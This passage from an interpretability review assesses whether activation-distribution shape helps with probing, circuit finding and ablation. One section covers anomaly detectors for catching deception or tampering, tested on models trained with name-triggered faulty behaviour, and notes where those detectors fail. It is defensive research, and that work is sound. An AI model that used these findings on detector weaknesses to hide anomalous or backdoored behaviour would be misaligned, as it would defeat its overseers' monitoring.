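The researchers also tried steering by moving activations towards a region's centre. A language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it fitted the intended concept. MFA's median combined score was roughly double that of SAE features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although MFA did worse in one of Llama's two layers. ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method, and mentioning the concept in the prompt both did better than MFA. Using more regions did not consistently help.

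Weighted by size, 96% of the parts in MFA's descriptions of activations were interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs. These percentages are hard to compare because MFA uses two large parts where an SAE uses many small ones, and the criteria differed. People judged whether similar activations shared a concept that distant ones lacked when assessing MFA's offset within a region, while a language model judged whether an existing description of each SAE feature fitted the text. The gap could therefore partly reflect poor descriptions of SAE features.

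### Learning the distribution by removing noise

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, dropped the assumption of Gaussian regions and trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Training takes a real activation z₀ and some Gaussian noise ε, and mixes them in a random proportion t:

z = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The network receives z and t and has to predict ε − z₀. If z₀ is 2, ε is −1 and t is 0.5, then z is 0.5 and the correct answer is −3. Subtracting t times −3 from z gives back z₀, which is 2.

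Usually, many different activations could have produced the same mixture. The best prediction is their average, weighted by how probable each one is, so the network has to learn which activations are common. To generate a new activation, one starts with pure noise and removes it in small steps, using the network's prediction at each step.

The researchers trained models with up to 3.4 billion parameters on a billion activations from Llama models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. They left out activations from the token that marks the start of a text, where massive activations usually appear.

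They judged the generated activations partly by Fréchet distance, which measures how far two sets of vectors differ in their means and covariance matrices. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the best diffusion model scored 0.53, compared with 1.99 for SAE reconstructions of real activations and 0.22 for two sets of real activations. But Fréchet distance doesn't measure other differences in the distribution's shape, so samples from a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance matrix would score about as well as real activations.

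Another check does depend on more than the mean and covariance. The researchers mixed real activations from the larger Llama with an equal share of noise, used the diffusion model to remove the noise and put the results back into Llama. This raised Llama's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. The two methods used different information, since the diffusion model started from a noisy activation and the SAE reconstructed from a short list of features.

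To look for interpretable features, the researchers used the diffusion model's own neurons, which they call meta-neurons. They gave the model an activation with a little noise and recorded how its neurons responded. For each of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, they used labelled examples to choose the single most useful meta-neuron and trained a classifier on that one number. They did the same with SAE features, residual-stream coordinates and Llama's own MLP neurons. The average AUROCs were:

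| Source of the number | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Residual-stream coordinate | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| MLP neuron | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Meta-neuron | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Meta-neurons did best, and larger diffusion models produced better ones. Having more candidates could explain part of their advantage over coordinates. The diffusion model for the larger Llama has about 98,000 meta-neurons, judging by its description, while the residual stream has only 4,096 coordinates. The number of candidates can't explain the advantage over the SAE, whose billion parameters imply more than 100,000 features.

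These comparisons are between single numbers, so a probe on the whole vector could still be more accurate. By the data-processing inequality, a meta-neuron adds no information to the full vector. The diffusion model instead concentrates the information in fewer variables, as ICA does, but with nonlinear functions.

### Still a summary statistic?

Both methods fit a large model instead of computing a summary statistic such as kurtosis, so they lose the histogram's advantage of needing little compute. An MFA with 32,000 regions for Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 billion parameters, more than the SAE that Luo and colleagues used for comparison. Their largest diffusion model took 5.6 days to train on one GPU.

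They are better seen as new feature methods that compete with SAEs. Their results are evidence that SAEs miss useful structure in the distribution of activations and that a model can find this structure without labels, but not that skewness, kurtosis or the number of peaks would find it. One could test this by calculating these statistics for each direction or region and checking whether they predict which components score well.

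A model of the whole distribution can estimate how probable a new activation is, which a dictionary of features doesn't directly provide. Luo and colleagues suggest that their model could flag unusual activations by its high loss on them, but they leave this for future work. Researchers have already tried the idea with much simpler models.

### Detecting unusual activations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed catching deception or tampering by looking for anomalies inside a network. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras guarding a diamond will show. The model might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The activations might differ between these two cases even though the prediction is the same. A researcher with many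 activations from ordinary cases could then treat an unusual one as a warning, even without any examples of tampering.

A common way to measure how unusual an activation is uses the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the ordinary activations. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation x is

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

This measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between coordinates. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a point 5 units from the mean along the first has a distance of 5, while a point 5 units from the mean along the second has a distance of 0.5.

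One can calculate the distance for any distribution with an invertible covariance matrix, but it is the natural choice if the activations are Gaussian. The logarithm of a Gaussian's density is −D²/2 plus a constant, so a larger distance always means a lower density. This is no longer true if the ordinary activations form two separate clusters, because a point halfway between them could be very unusual and still have a distance near zero.

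In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this and other detectors on models they had trained with two groups of names. The models were trained to answer correctly if a prompt contained a name from the group that included "Alice", and to use a faulty rule if it contained a name from the group that included "Bob". EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, had earlier obtained an average AUROC of 0.95 using only the names Alice and Bob, but a detector could achieve this just by noticing an unfamiliar name.

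In the harder version, the detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four Alice-like names. They then had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like behaviour on hard questions with new names. The average AUROCs across datasets were:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Number of SAE features never active in normal cases | – | 0.737 |
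| Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around a point and around its neighbours, so it doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution. Its advantage over Mahalanobis distance was small, and in EleutherAI's earlier results for Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored higher, at 0.871 compared with 0.846. The quantum entropy score also uses unlabelled test data to find directions in which the new activations vary more than the normal ones, so it is less suited to catching an anomaly the first time it happens.

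Detector performance differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. In Llama, the best detectors for arithmetic were almost perfect, but most detectors did little better than chance on the other tasks. Some of the models for those tasks had barely learned the faulty rule, though this doesn't explain every failure. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

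Most of the detectors also succeeded and failed on the same datasets and layers. Across these, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the SAE count. Johnston and colleagues found that performance depended closely on the distance between the two groups' mean activations, relative to the total variance. No detector did well when the squared distance was less than 1% of the total variance, and few did badly when it was more than 10%. Detectors that could in principle respond to many kinds of change seem to have worked mainly when the mean had shifted.

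EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also tested detectors based on the estimated effects of components on the model's answer, which come closer than activations to describing how the model reached it. These detectors did not consistently beat those that used only activations. In one example, which used questions about city populations, the estimated effects in an early layer varied much more in anomalous cases than in normal ones along the main direction of variation, but the two groups did not form separate clusters there.

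### Would heavier tails help?

The 2024 forum post suggested that anomaly detectors might improve if they allowed for the heavy tails and small secondary peaks in activation distributions. But some heavy-tailed models can't improve on a Gaussian's ranking. The density of a multivariate Student's t distribution, like that of a Gaussian, falls steadily as the Mahalanobis distance rises. If the two distributions have the same centre and the same covariance matrix up to scale, they rank all activations in the same order and give the same AUROC.

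Heavier tails would still affect where to set the alarm threshold. If the projections followed a logistic distribution, a threshold chosen for a Gaussian would produce far more false alarms than expected.

Modelling each coordinate as a separate heavy-tailed variable can change which points rank as most unusual. Consider the points (4, 0) and (2.5, 2.5) in two standardised coordinates. A Gaussian model adds up squares, giving 16 and 12.5, so the first point is more unusual. A model with independent Laplace distributions adds up absolute values, giving 4 and 5, so the second is more unusual. Whether this helps depends on whether real anomalies look more like one extreme value or many moderate ones.

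Johnston and colleagues came closest to testing such a model. They used a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation of a complicated distribution into a simple one, here a set of independent Laplace variables. Scoring Llama's activations by their Laplace density gave an average AUROC of 0.581. Mahalanobis distance gave 0.737 after the same transformation and 0.741 on the raw activations.

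This counts against the proposal, but it isn't a fair test of heavy tails. The researchers trained the flow on the original Llama model, before teaching the model the two behaviours. They did not refit the flow's Laplace distribution to the normal examples, although the Mahalanobis detector used those examples. EleutherAI suspected that the extra training or the style of the prompts had shifted all the activations, so that the Laplace density no longer described the normal ones. A better test would fit a Gaussian and a heavy-tailed distribution to the same normal examples.

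Allowing for more than one peak did not help in the only comparison available for Mistral. A detector that fitted one Gaussian to the normal data and another to the unlabelled test data had an average AUROC of 0.828. Repeatedly adjusting the two Gaussians to divide the test data between them lowered this to 0.778.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

A much simpler statistic, the average difference in activations, has done better at revealing hidden changes to a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on random text unrelated to that subject and averaged the difference between their activations at the first few tokens. When they added this average difference to the model's activations, the model wrote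 text that resembled the fine-tuning data in style and content. An AI agent that could use these differences was much better at identifying the subject of the fine-tuning than agents that could only question the model.

This method doesn't require anyone to label the texts or know the subject in advance, so it achieves part of what unsupervised methods are meant to do. But the signal is a shift in the mean. Standardising each model's activations separately, the first step in measuring shape, would remove it. The method also needs a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The trace may be specific to narrow training, since mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed it.

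## Does distribution shape help to find or test circuits?

A shift in the mean can reveal the subject of a model's fine-tuning, but not which components produce the new behaviour or how they work together. Circuit analysis tries to answer those questions. Unusual histograms might help researchers choose which components to study, and a component's histogram might help them choose a value to replace its activation during an intervention.

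### Choosing which components to study

One reason to choose components by their histograms is a guess that unusual distributions go with specialised jobs. For example, a neuron whose values form two separate peaks might work as a switch. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found that most neurons inside attention heads had a single peak at zero, but a few did not, including one with two peaks, neither at zero. They suggested studying such neurons more closely in future work.

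A direct test would rank a model's components by the shape of their activation distributions and compare the top of the list with a circuit already found through interventions. Nobody appears to have done this, but two results on Llama 3.1 8B would make it possible. Kong and colleagues ranked the model's neurons by Wasserstein distance and found that the top 1% mattered for grammar. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports about 200 MLP neurons that almost reproduce the model's subject–verb agreement when all the other MLP neurons stay at their average values.

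The closest precedent is *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which studied attention heads in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model using 20 of its solutions to mathematics problems. For each head, the study measured how much attention every sentence received from later sentences and took the kurtosis of those values, which is higher when a head concentrates its attention on a few sentences. Disabling high-kurtosis heads reduced the model's accuracy more than disabling random heads. Ranking by shape therefore found heads that mattered more than average, but random selection is a weak baseline. The study also used attention weights across sentences rather than activations across tokens, and it did not compare its heads with a known circuit.

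In one case, activation distributions led researchers to important neurons. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models whether statements were true or false and noticed a few "core" neurons whose activations separated the two kinds of statement especially sharply. Replacing the activations of one or two of these neurons with their activations from the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of each model's preference for the right answer.

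If the separation is wide enough, such a neuron's activations have two peaks on an equal mix of true and false statements, so a search for bimodality might have found it without labels. But comparing its mean activations on true and false statements would have found it too. The researchers also recovered the core neurons from the weights alone, by listing the neurons and directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

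### What a histogram leaves out

The main objection to choosing components by distribution shape is that a distribution describes when a component is active, not what it does downstream. For example, two neurons with the same input weights but opposite output weights have identical activation histograms, but their contributions to the residual stream cancel out.

Methods that search for circuits combine both kinds of information. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* scores each neuron by

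(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on a sentence, v(x′) is its activation when the subject is switched between singular and plural, and m is the model's preference for the correct verb. In the study's best version, the gradient comes from a linear approximation of the model. A neuron whose activation changes by 4 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.04, while one whose activation changes by 0.5 with a gradient of 1 scores 0.5. A histogram doesn't show the gradient, and standardising it also removes the size of the change.

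*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adds that activations do not always show which parts of the input made a feature active. Its method traces a feature's activation back through attention heads to earlier tokens, and its effects forward to the tokens the model produces. The paper still uses the activation distribution to choose examples, dividing it into 20 bands and giving extra weight to the rarer ones so that the sample covers the feature's whole range.

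Entropy neurons, which control how confident a model is, show that a histogram of a neuron's activations can miss much of what the neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues had described one in GPT-2 Medium that works through the final normalisation step. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They picked out six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that had large output weights but nearly the same direct effect on every word in the vocabulary. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons were probably useful in some less direct way.

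This happens because of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector of 768 coordinates into scores for 50,257 tokens. About a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the scores, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively along them. Their output makes the vector longer, and normalisation then divides the whole vector by its increased size. If this halves the scores of two candidate words from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1, the probability of the first falls from 88% to 73%.

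To confirm this, the researchers fixed each neuron at its mean activation, first letting the normalisation adjust and then keeping its scale constant. For 100 random neurons, the two versions had about the same effect on the model's loss. For entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller when the scale stayed constant. The evidence for their role therefore came from weights and interventions, and a histogram of their activations could at most have helped to identify them as candidates.

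A neuron's inputs can be just as hard to work out from its activations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* individually examines 20 of the 86 non-zero input weights of the neuron whose activations are highest on verbs of speech and lowest on "is" and "are". Six raise the activation on verbs of speech. Three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Seven respond to commas and full stops, and the other three to narrower patterns. The study attributes much of the drop on "is" and "are" to the punctuation weights, because in its texts these words often come soon after a comma or full stop.

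The study argues that these separate roles cannot be recovered from the activation alone. If one weight contributes +3 and another −3, the activation is the same as if neither had contributed. However, the weight-based method shows when a weight matters but not what it computes, and the description of the weight for "would" and "could" failed the study's test. The model was also unusual, because its training had forced most of its weights to zero. In that model, 9.6% of the sampled non-zero weights had a description that held up reliably on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

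Activations can also help identify a neuron's role when its weights are not enough. Gerstner and Schütze used vocabulary kurtosis to find neurons that promote or suppress particular sets of words. For gated neurons, they could not tell promotion from suppression using the weights alone, because the activation can be positive or negative and changing its sign reverses the effect. The alignment between a neuron's two sets of input weights gives some indication of the usual sign, but a histogram of activations would show it directly.

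### Choosing a replacement value

Distributions have a clearer use once a researcher has picked a component and wants to disable it. The common options, and one newer proposal, are:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over a collection of texts.
- **Resample ablation** uses the component's activation on some other input.
- **Peak ablation**, which Pochinkov and colleagues proposed, sets it to its most common value. They divide the neuron's values into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest one.

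Suppose a neuron's values form two equally common Gaussian peaks at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its mean is 0, but it comes within 0.5 of 0 only about once in 3.5 million tokens, so zero and mean ablation both give the later layers a value they almost never receive. Resampling gives them a common value, but half the time that value comes from the same peak as the original and changes very little. Peak ablation also gives them a common value, but the choice between two equal peaks is arbitrary, and the neuron no longer switches between them.

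Replacing a neuron's activation with a value it often takes can disturb it more than replacing it with the mean. Mean ablation moves this neuron by about 2 on every token, for a mean squared change of about 4. Resampling and peak ablation move it by about 4 on half the tokens and hardly at all on the rest, for a mean squared change of about 8. Which method does more damage depends on how the later layers respond to unusual values and to large changes.

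Pochinkov and colleagues compared the methods by ablating randomly chosen neurons in the attention heads of three text models and one image model. After they ablated half of the neurons, the models' accuracy (in percent) was:

| Model | No ablation | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 27.0 |
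| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 24.8 |
| ViT (images) | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the text models, but its lead over mean ablation was at most about two points. In OPT and RoBERTa, results varied by almost that much between random selections of neurons. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, the order reversed, and accuracy was 6.4% with peak ablation, 10.5% with mean ablation and 11.2% with zero ablation.

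Small differences are expected because the peak, the mean and zero are nearly equal for most of these neurons. The choice among them should matter most for the bimodal neurons, which the experiment did not ablate separately. Resampling may have done so badly because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels, whereas circuit researchers usually take them from a prompt that closely matches the original.

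Pochinkov and colleagues reason that every constant removes the same information, so the constant that does the least damage must add the least noise. Optimal ablation searches for that constant directly. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, it starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent until the model does as well as possible on the task. This requires no histogram, so the peak's remaining advantage would be that it takes less compute to find.

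*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also suggests that the exact shape may not matter much. The study looked for backup heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for picking the right name to finish a sentence. These heads become more important when the circuit's main heads stop working. The simplest method, which ranks heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, found backups with an AUC of 0.603 under zero ablation and 0.753 under mean ablation, so the choice of replacement value mattered. But resampled activations, which keep the real distribution's shape, gave 0.691, no better than the 0.699 from Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation in each coordinate. The study's own method, which measures heads' effects after disabling the main ones, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 whichever replacement value it used.

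Ahmad and colleagues explain why a component's apparent importance can depend on the replacement value. They express each value v as a "dose":

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

Here a is the neuron's normal activation on a statement, a′ is its activation on the version with the opposite truth value, and m is the average of the two. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to m, and −1 sets it to a′.

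If the neuron with two peaks is at +2 for a true statement and −2 for the false version, mean ablation is a dose of 0, while resampling is a dose of about +1 or −1 with equal probability. Ahmad and colleagues found the same problem with their core neurons, where resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements makes the sign of the dose random. Mean ablation can also produce large doses. If a statement and its opposite give activations of 1.2 and 0.8, setting the neuron to its mean of 0 is a dose of −5. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude.

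These differences matter because later parts of the network respond to the dose. Of the 81 later neurons and directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 made contributions that rose or fell reliably with the dose, roughly linearly between −1 and +1. For 52 of these, weakening the core signal shifted the contribution towards the right answer, which can look like self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components already opposed the core signal and that the ablation only released this opposition. The amount of apparent repair would then depend on a dose determined by the data. Their main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, though seven of ten heads in the GPT-2 Small circuit followed the same pattern.

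### Activations that would not occur naturally

Replacing a neuron's activation with a value that is normal for that neuron can still create an abnormal combination of activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which natural activations fill a disc, here taken to have radius 1 and be centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc even though each coordinate is within its normal range. The paper proves that trying every such combination will produce at least one point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

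They also measured the earth mover's distance (also called Wasserstein distance) between natural activations and those produced by three common methods: patching along a difference in means, reconstruction by an SAE, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions to swap between inputs. For all three, the distance was greater than when they compared natural activations with themselves.

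Such a departure is harmless to many conclusions if the later layers ignore it. But it can also trigger a computation that never happens normally. Suppose that a later layer computes

ReLU(a + 1) − 2 ReLU(a) + ReLU(a − 1)

where a is the neuron with peaks at −2 and +2. The result is 0 at both peaks but 1 at a = 0. Mean ablation would activate this pathway, and a researcher could mistake its effect for the neuron's normal role.

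Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether one can detect such mistakes. They added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure the pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. By switching a pathway off, they could tell whether an intervention had produced the expected answer only because of that pathway. They did this for about 1.4 million interventions on subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she".

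Measuring how far the altered activation lay from natural ones did not identify the misleading successes. For two standard distance measures, the average AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did.

Looking at the distributions of later neurons worked much better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later MLP neuron on normal prompts that led to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then forced the neurons to stay within these ranges during the intervention and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. This measure detected misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. The AUROC fell to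 between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. Comparing whole activation vectors with similar natural ones raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases, but it was 0.48 for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

This is a practical use for activation histograms in testing circuits, although it uses their range rather than their skewness, kurtosis or number of peaks. The number of peaks could matter too, because a single range covering both peaks of the example neuron runs from about −2.9 to +2.9 and so includes 0, which is an abnormal value for that neuron. Using a separate range for each answer would exclude 0 if each peak went with a different answer. Estimating the neuron's density would identify 0 as abnormal whether or not the peaks went with different answers.

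The problem is most serious for methods that search for a successful intervention. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models whose hidden pathways visibly affected individual neurons, and 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their normal ranges. That share was about 30% for the agreement task in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. One remedy is to correct the altered activation, as Luo and colleagues do with a diffusion model when steering. But the low AUROCs for distance suggest that an activation can look natural where the intervention takes place and still have unnatural effects later in the network.

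### When the inputs change

The right replacement value also depends on which texts a researcher collects activations from. If the neuron with two peaks is near +2 on only 1% of tokens instead of half, its mean moves from 0 to −1.96. Mean ablation then gives it one of its most common values instead of one in the empty middle. The neuron would also move from near the bottom of a kurtosis ranking towards the top, like the neuron for French text in the earlier example.

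Circuits vary with the input too, and how much they vary depends on the size of their parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models. Parts that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits typically made up 88.6% of each circuit when the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

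The larger parts recurred partly because they were useful across tasks. With the same extraction method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task. A histogram pooled over many examples might therefore help find the few neurons that recur, but it cannot show which others matter for a particular example.

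Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with tokens of one frequency also helped with tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency also gave different circuits that worked equally well. To check that their tests could detect real differences, the researchers trained small models to solve a task in two distinct ways, and the tests distinguished the two.

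This makes it harder to compare a shape ranking with "the" known circuit, because the ranking might match one valid circuit well and another poorly. The circuit found also depends on the extraction method. Li and Subramani used two methods to find component circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, whereas one method's circuits for different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. It would be fairer to compare the ranking with the parts that recur across repeated searches, methods and sets of inputs.

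The shape ranking would also need to be stable. Bogdan and colleagues calculated kurtosis for each attention head separately on two halves of their problems, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.67. Many of the same heads stood out in both halves, but all the problems were in mathematics, and a change of subject could alter the ranking more.

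## What experiment would show that distribution shape adds something?

Comparing distribution shape with a trained probe, an SAE or a known circuit would settle whether shape adds anything, but many studies of shape don't make this comparison. None of the three would be especially difficult, though what counts as success depends on the claim being tested.

If shape contains information that the other tools can't recover, adding shape statistics to a strong probe should improve its predictions on new texts. If shape only gives the same answer more efficiently, it has to match the best alternative with fewer labels or less computation. If shape helps researchers choose which components to study, ranking components by shape has to identify some that affect the model's behavior when someone intervenes on them and that probes and SAEs missed with the same resources.

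### How researchers tested SAEs

The "quiver of arrows" approach in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) is a good model for the first of these tests. A hypothetical researcher tries several standard probing methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. The test is whether adding SAE probes to the options improves the result on separate test data.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a historical figure was a politician. For each task, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token and trained five kinds of probe on it: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and an MLP. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes.

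With plenty of training data, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the test score because it may score best on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data. The researchers chose the SAEs and the number of features partly using test scores, but this would have favoured the SAE probes, so it doesn't weaken the negative result.

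SAE features also gave no meaningful advantage in harder conditions, when the researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Validation scores became unreliable when they flipped up to half of the training labels or tested on prompts unlike the training ones, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again did no better on average.

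A method based on shape could look better than it is if its baselines use less of the text, as happened with SAE probes. Last-token SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes instead used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, this rose to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. Once the baselines could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from the unfair comparison.

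### The same test for shape statistics

The same set of options could include shape statistics. For each text, one would project every token's activation onto a few hundred directions, such as neurons or ICA directions, and calculate the skewness, excess kurtosis and Wasserstein distance along each one. A probe would then use the statistics that differ most between the classes in the training data.

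The baselines should use the same tokens as the method being tested. They should include a probe that attends to the whole text, a quadratic probe, and probes that use the mean and variance along each of the same directions. It would also help to add the statistics in stages: first the means, then the variances, then the shape statistics. Only an improvement at the last stage would be evidence that shape adds something. An improvement from adding the variances would show that spread matters.

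*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used a similar design to test a different statistic, the probability that a model assigns to a sentence. It added this probability to a probe that predicts from the model's hidden states whether the sentence is grammatical, which helped very little. A linear regression could recover the probability fairly well from the hidden states, so the probe already had access to much of it. The equivalent check for shape is to try to predict each text's kurtosis from the activations that the baseline uses. If that works well, there is little reason to expect that adding kurtosis will improve the baseline.

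An experiment can also test whether shape explains the success of an existing probe. *Fresh in memory* (2025) did this with probes that detect whether a model saw some information early or late in its training. It selected examples so that the two groups had matching distributions of six activation statistics: the vector's length, its largest value and its first four moments. It then trained new probes on the matched examples and, as a control, on the same number of randomly chosen examples. The probes trained on matched examples did worse than the controls at only two or three of the last ten tokens, so shape explained little of the signal.

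To test whether shape statistics reduce the labels or computation needed, the experiment would plot test score against number of labels, including any used to choose directions or cut-offs. Computation is harder to compare. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), training each SAE on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one GPU, far longer than computing a histogram. But many open models already have public SAEs, which take little computation to use. Shape statistics would therefore save the most computation on models for which nobody has trained SAEs.

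### Finding what an SAE missed

To test whether shape helps in deciding where to look, one could rank neurons separately by shape, variance, firing rate and a gradient-based method, then take the top 100 from each ranking, along with 100 random neurons. One would then intervene on each neuron and count how many in each list matter for a chosen behaviour. If 15 of the 100 neurons chosen by shape mattered, compared with 5 of the 100 chosen by variance, the difference would be 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 4. Lists of this length are therefore just long enough to detect a threefold improvement of this kind.

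The requirement that SAEs missed the component could be easy to meet, because SAEs may miss many features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. In their more realistic version, the rarest features were active about once in 316,000 samples and the most common about once in 16. Three of the four types of SAE found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. All four found mainly the most common features, even though the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. If one SAE misses a neuron, that is therefore only weak evidence that the neuron is hard to find, and it would be better to compare against several SAEs with different designs.

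Kurtosis would miss much the same features in these artificial data, even though rare features have heavy tails. About 20 features are active at a time, and if each has a strength of 1, their overlap adds noise with a variance of about 0.2 to any projection. The excess kurtosis is about 0.15 along a random direction and about 0.34 along the direction of a feature that is active 1% of the time. But a feature that is active once in 10,000 samples adds only about 0.0025. It is too weak to stand out from the noise, and kurtosis would reveal it only if it were stronger.

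Interventions can also confirm only that a neuron chosen for the two peaks in its activation distribution affects the network's output, not that it works as a switch, because several explanations can fit the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions and enumerated the possible explanations of how each one worked. For a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, it found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several consistent interpretations of a single circuit.

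### Controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports something similar in a language model with random weights. With 300 film reviews, several of the model's principal components correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. According to the paper, a harder problem is a result that is much better than chance but no better than a random network's.

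*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared trained Pythia models with copies whose weights were replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. At the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters, explanations of SAE features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained model, but at the smallest size they scored lower for the random copies. When every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, the scores fell to near chance, so the high scores depended on tokens having consistent embeddings.

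But features in the random networks each tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, whereas features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. A shape statistic could easily fail in the same way, because a direction that responds to one rare token has a heavy tail even if the network has learned nothing. The study also found signs that random MLPs can make their inputs look sparser. So a shape statistic has to be compared with its value in a random network before it can count as evidence of learning.

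The choice of random network as a control matters too. The Wasserstein neurons in Pythia-1.4B started out nearly Gaussian, which suggests that their irregular shapes came from training. But the weights of an untrained network also differ in magnitude from those of a trained one. In the SAE study, networks with random weights matched in magnitude to the trained weights resembled the trained model more than networks at the start of training did, so they are the stricter control.

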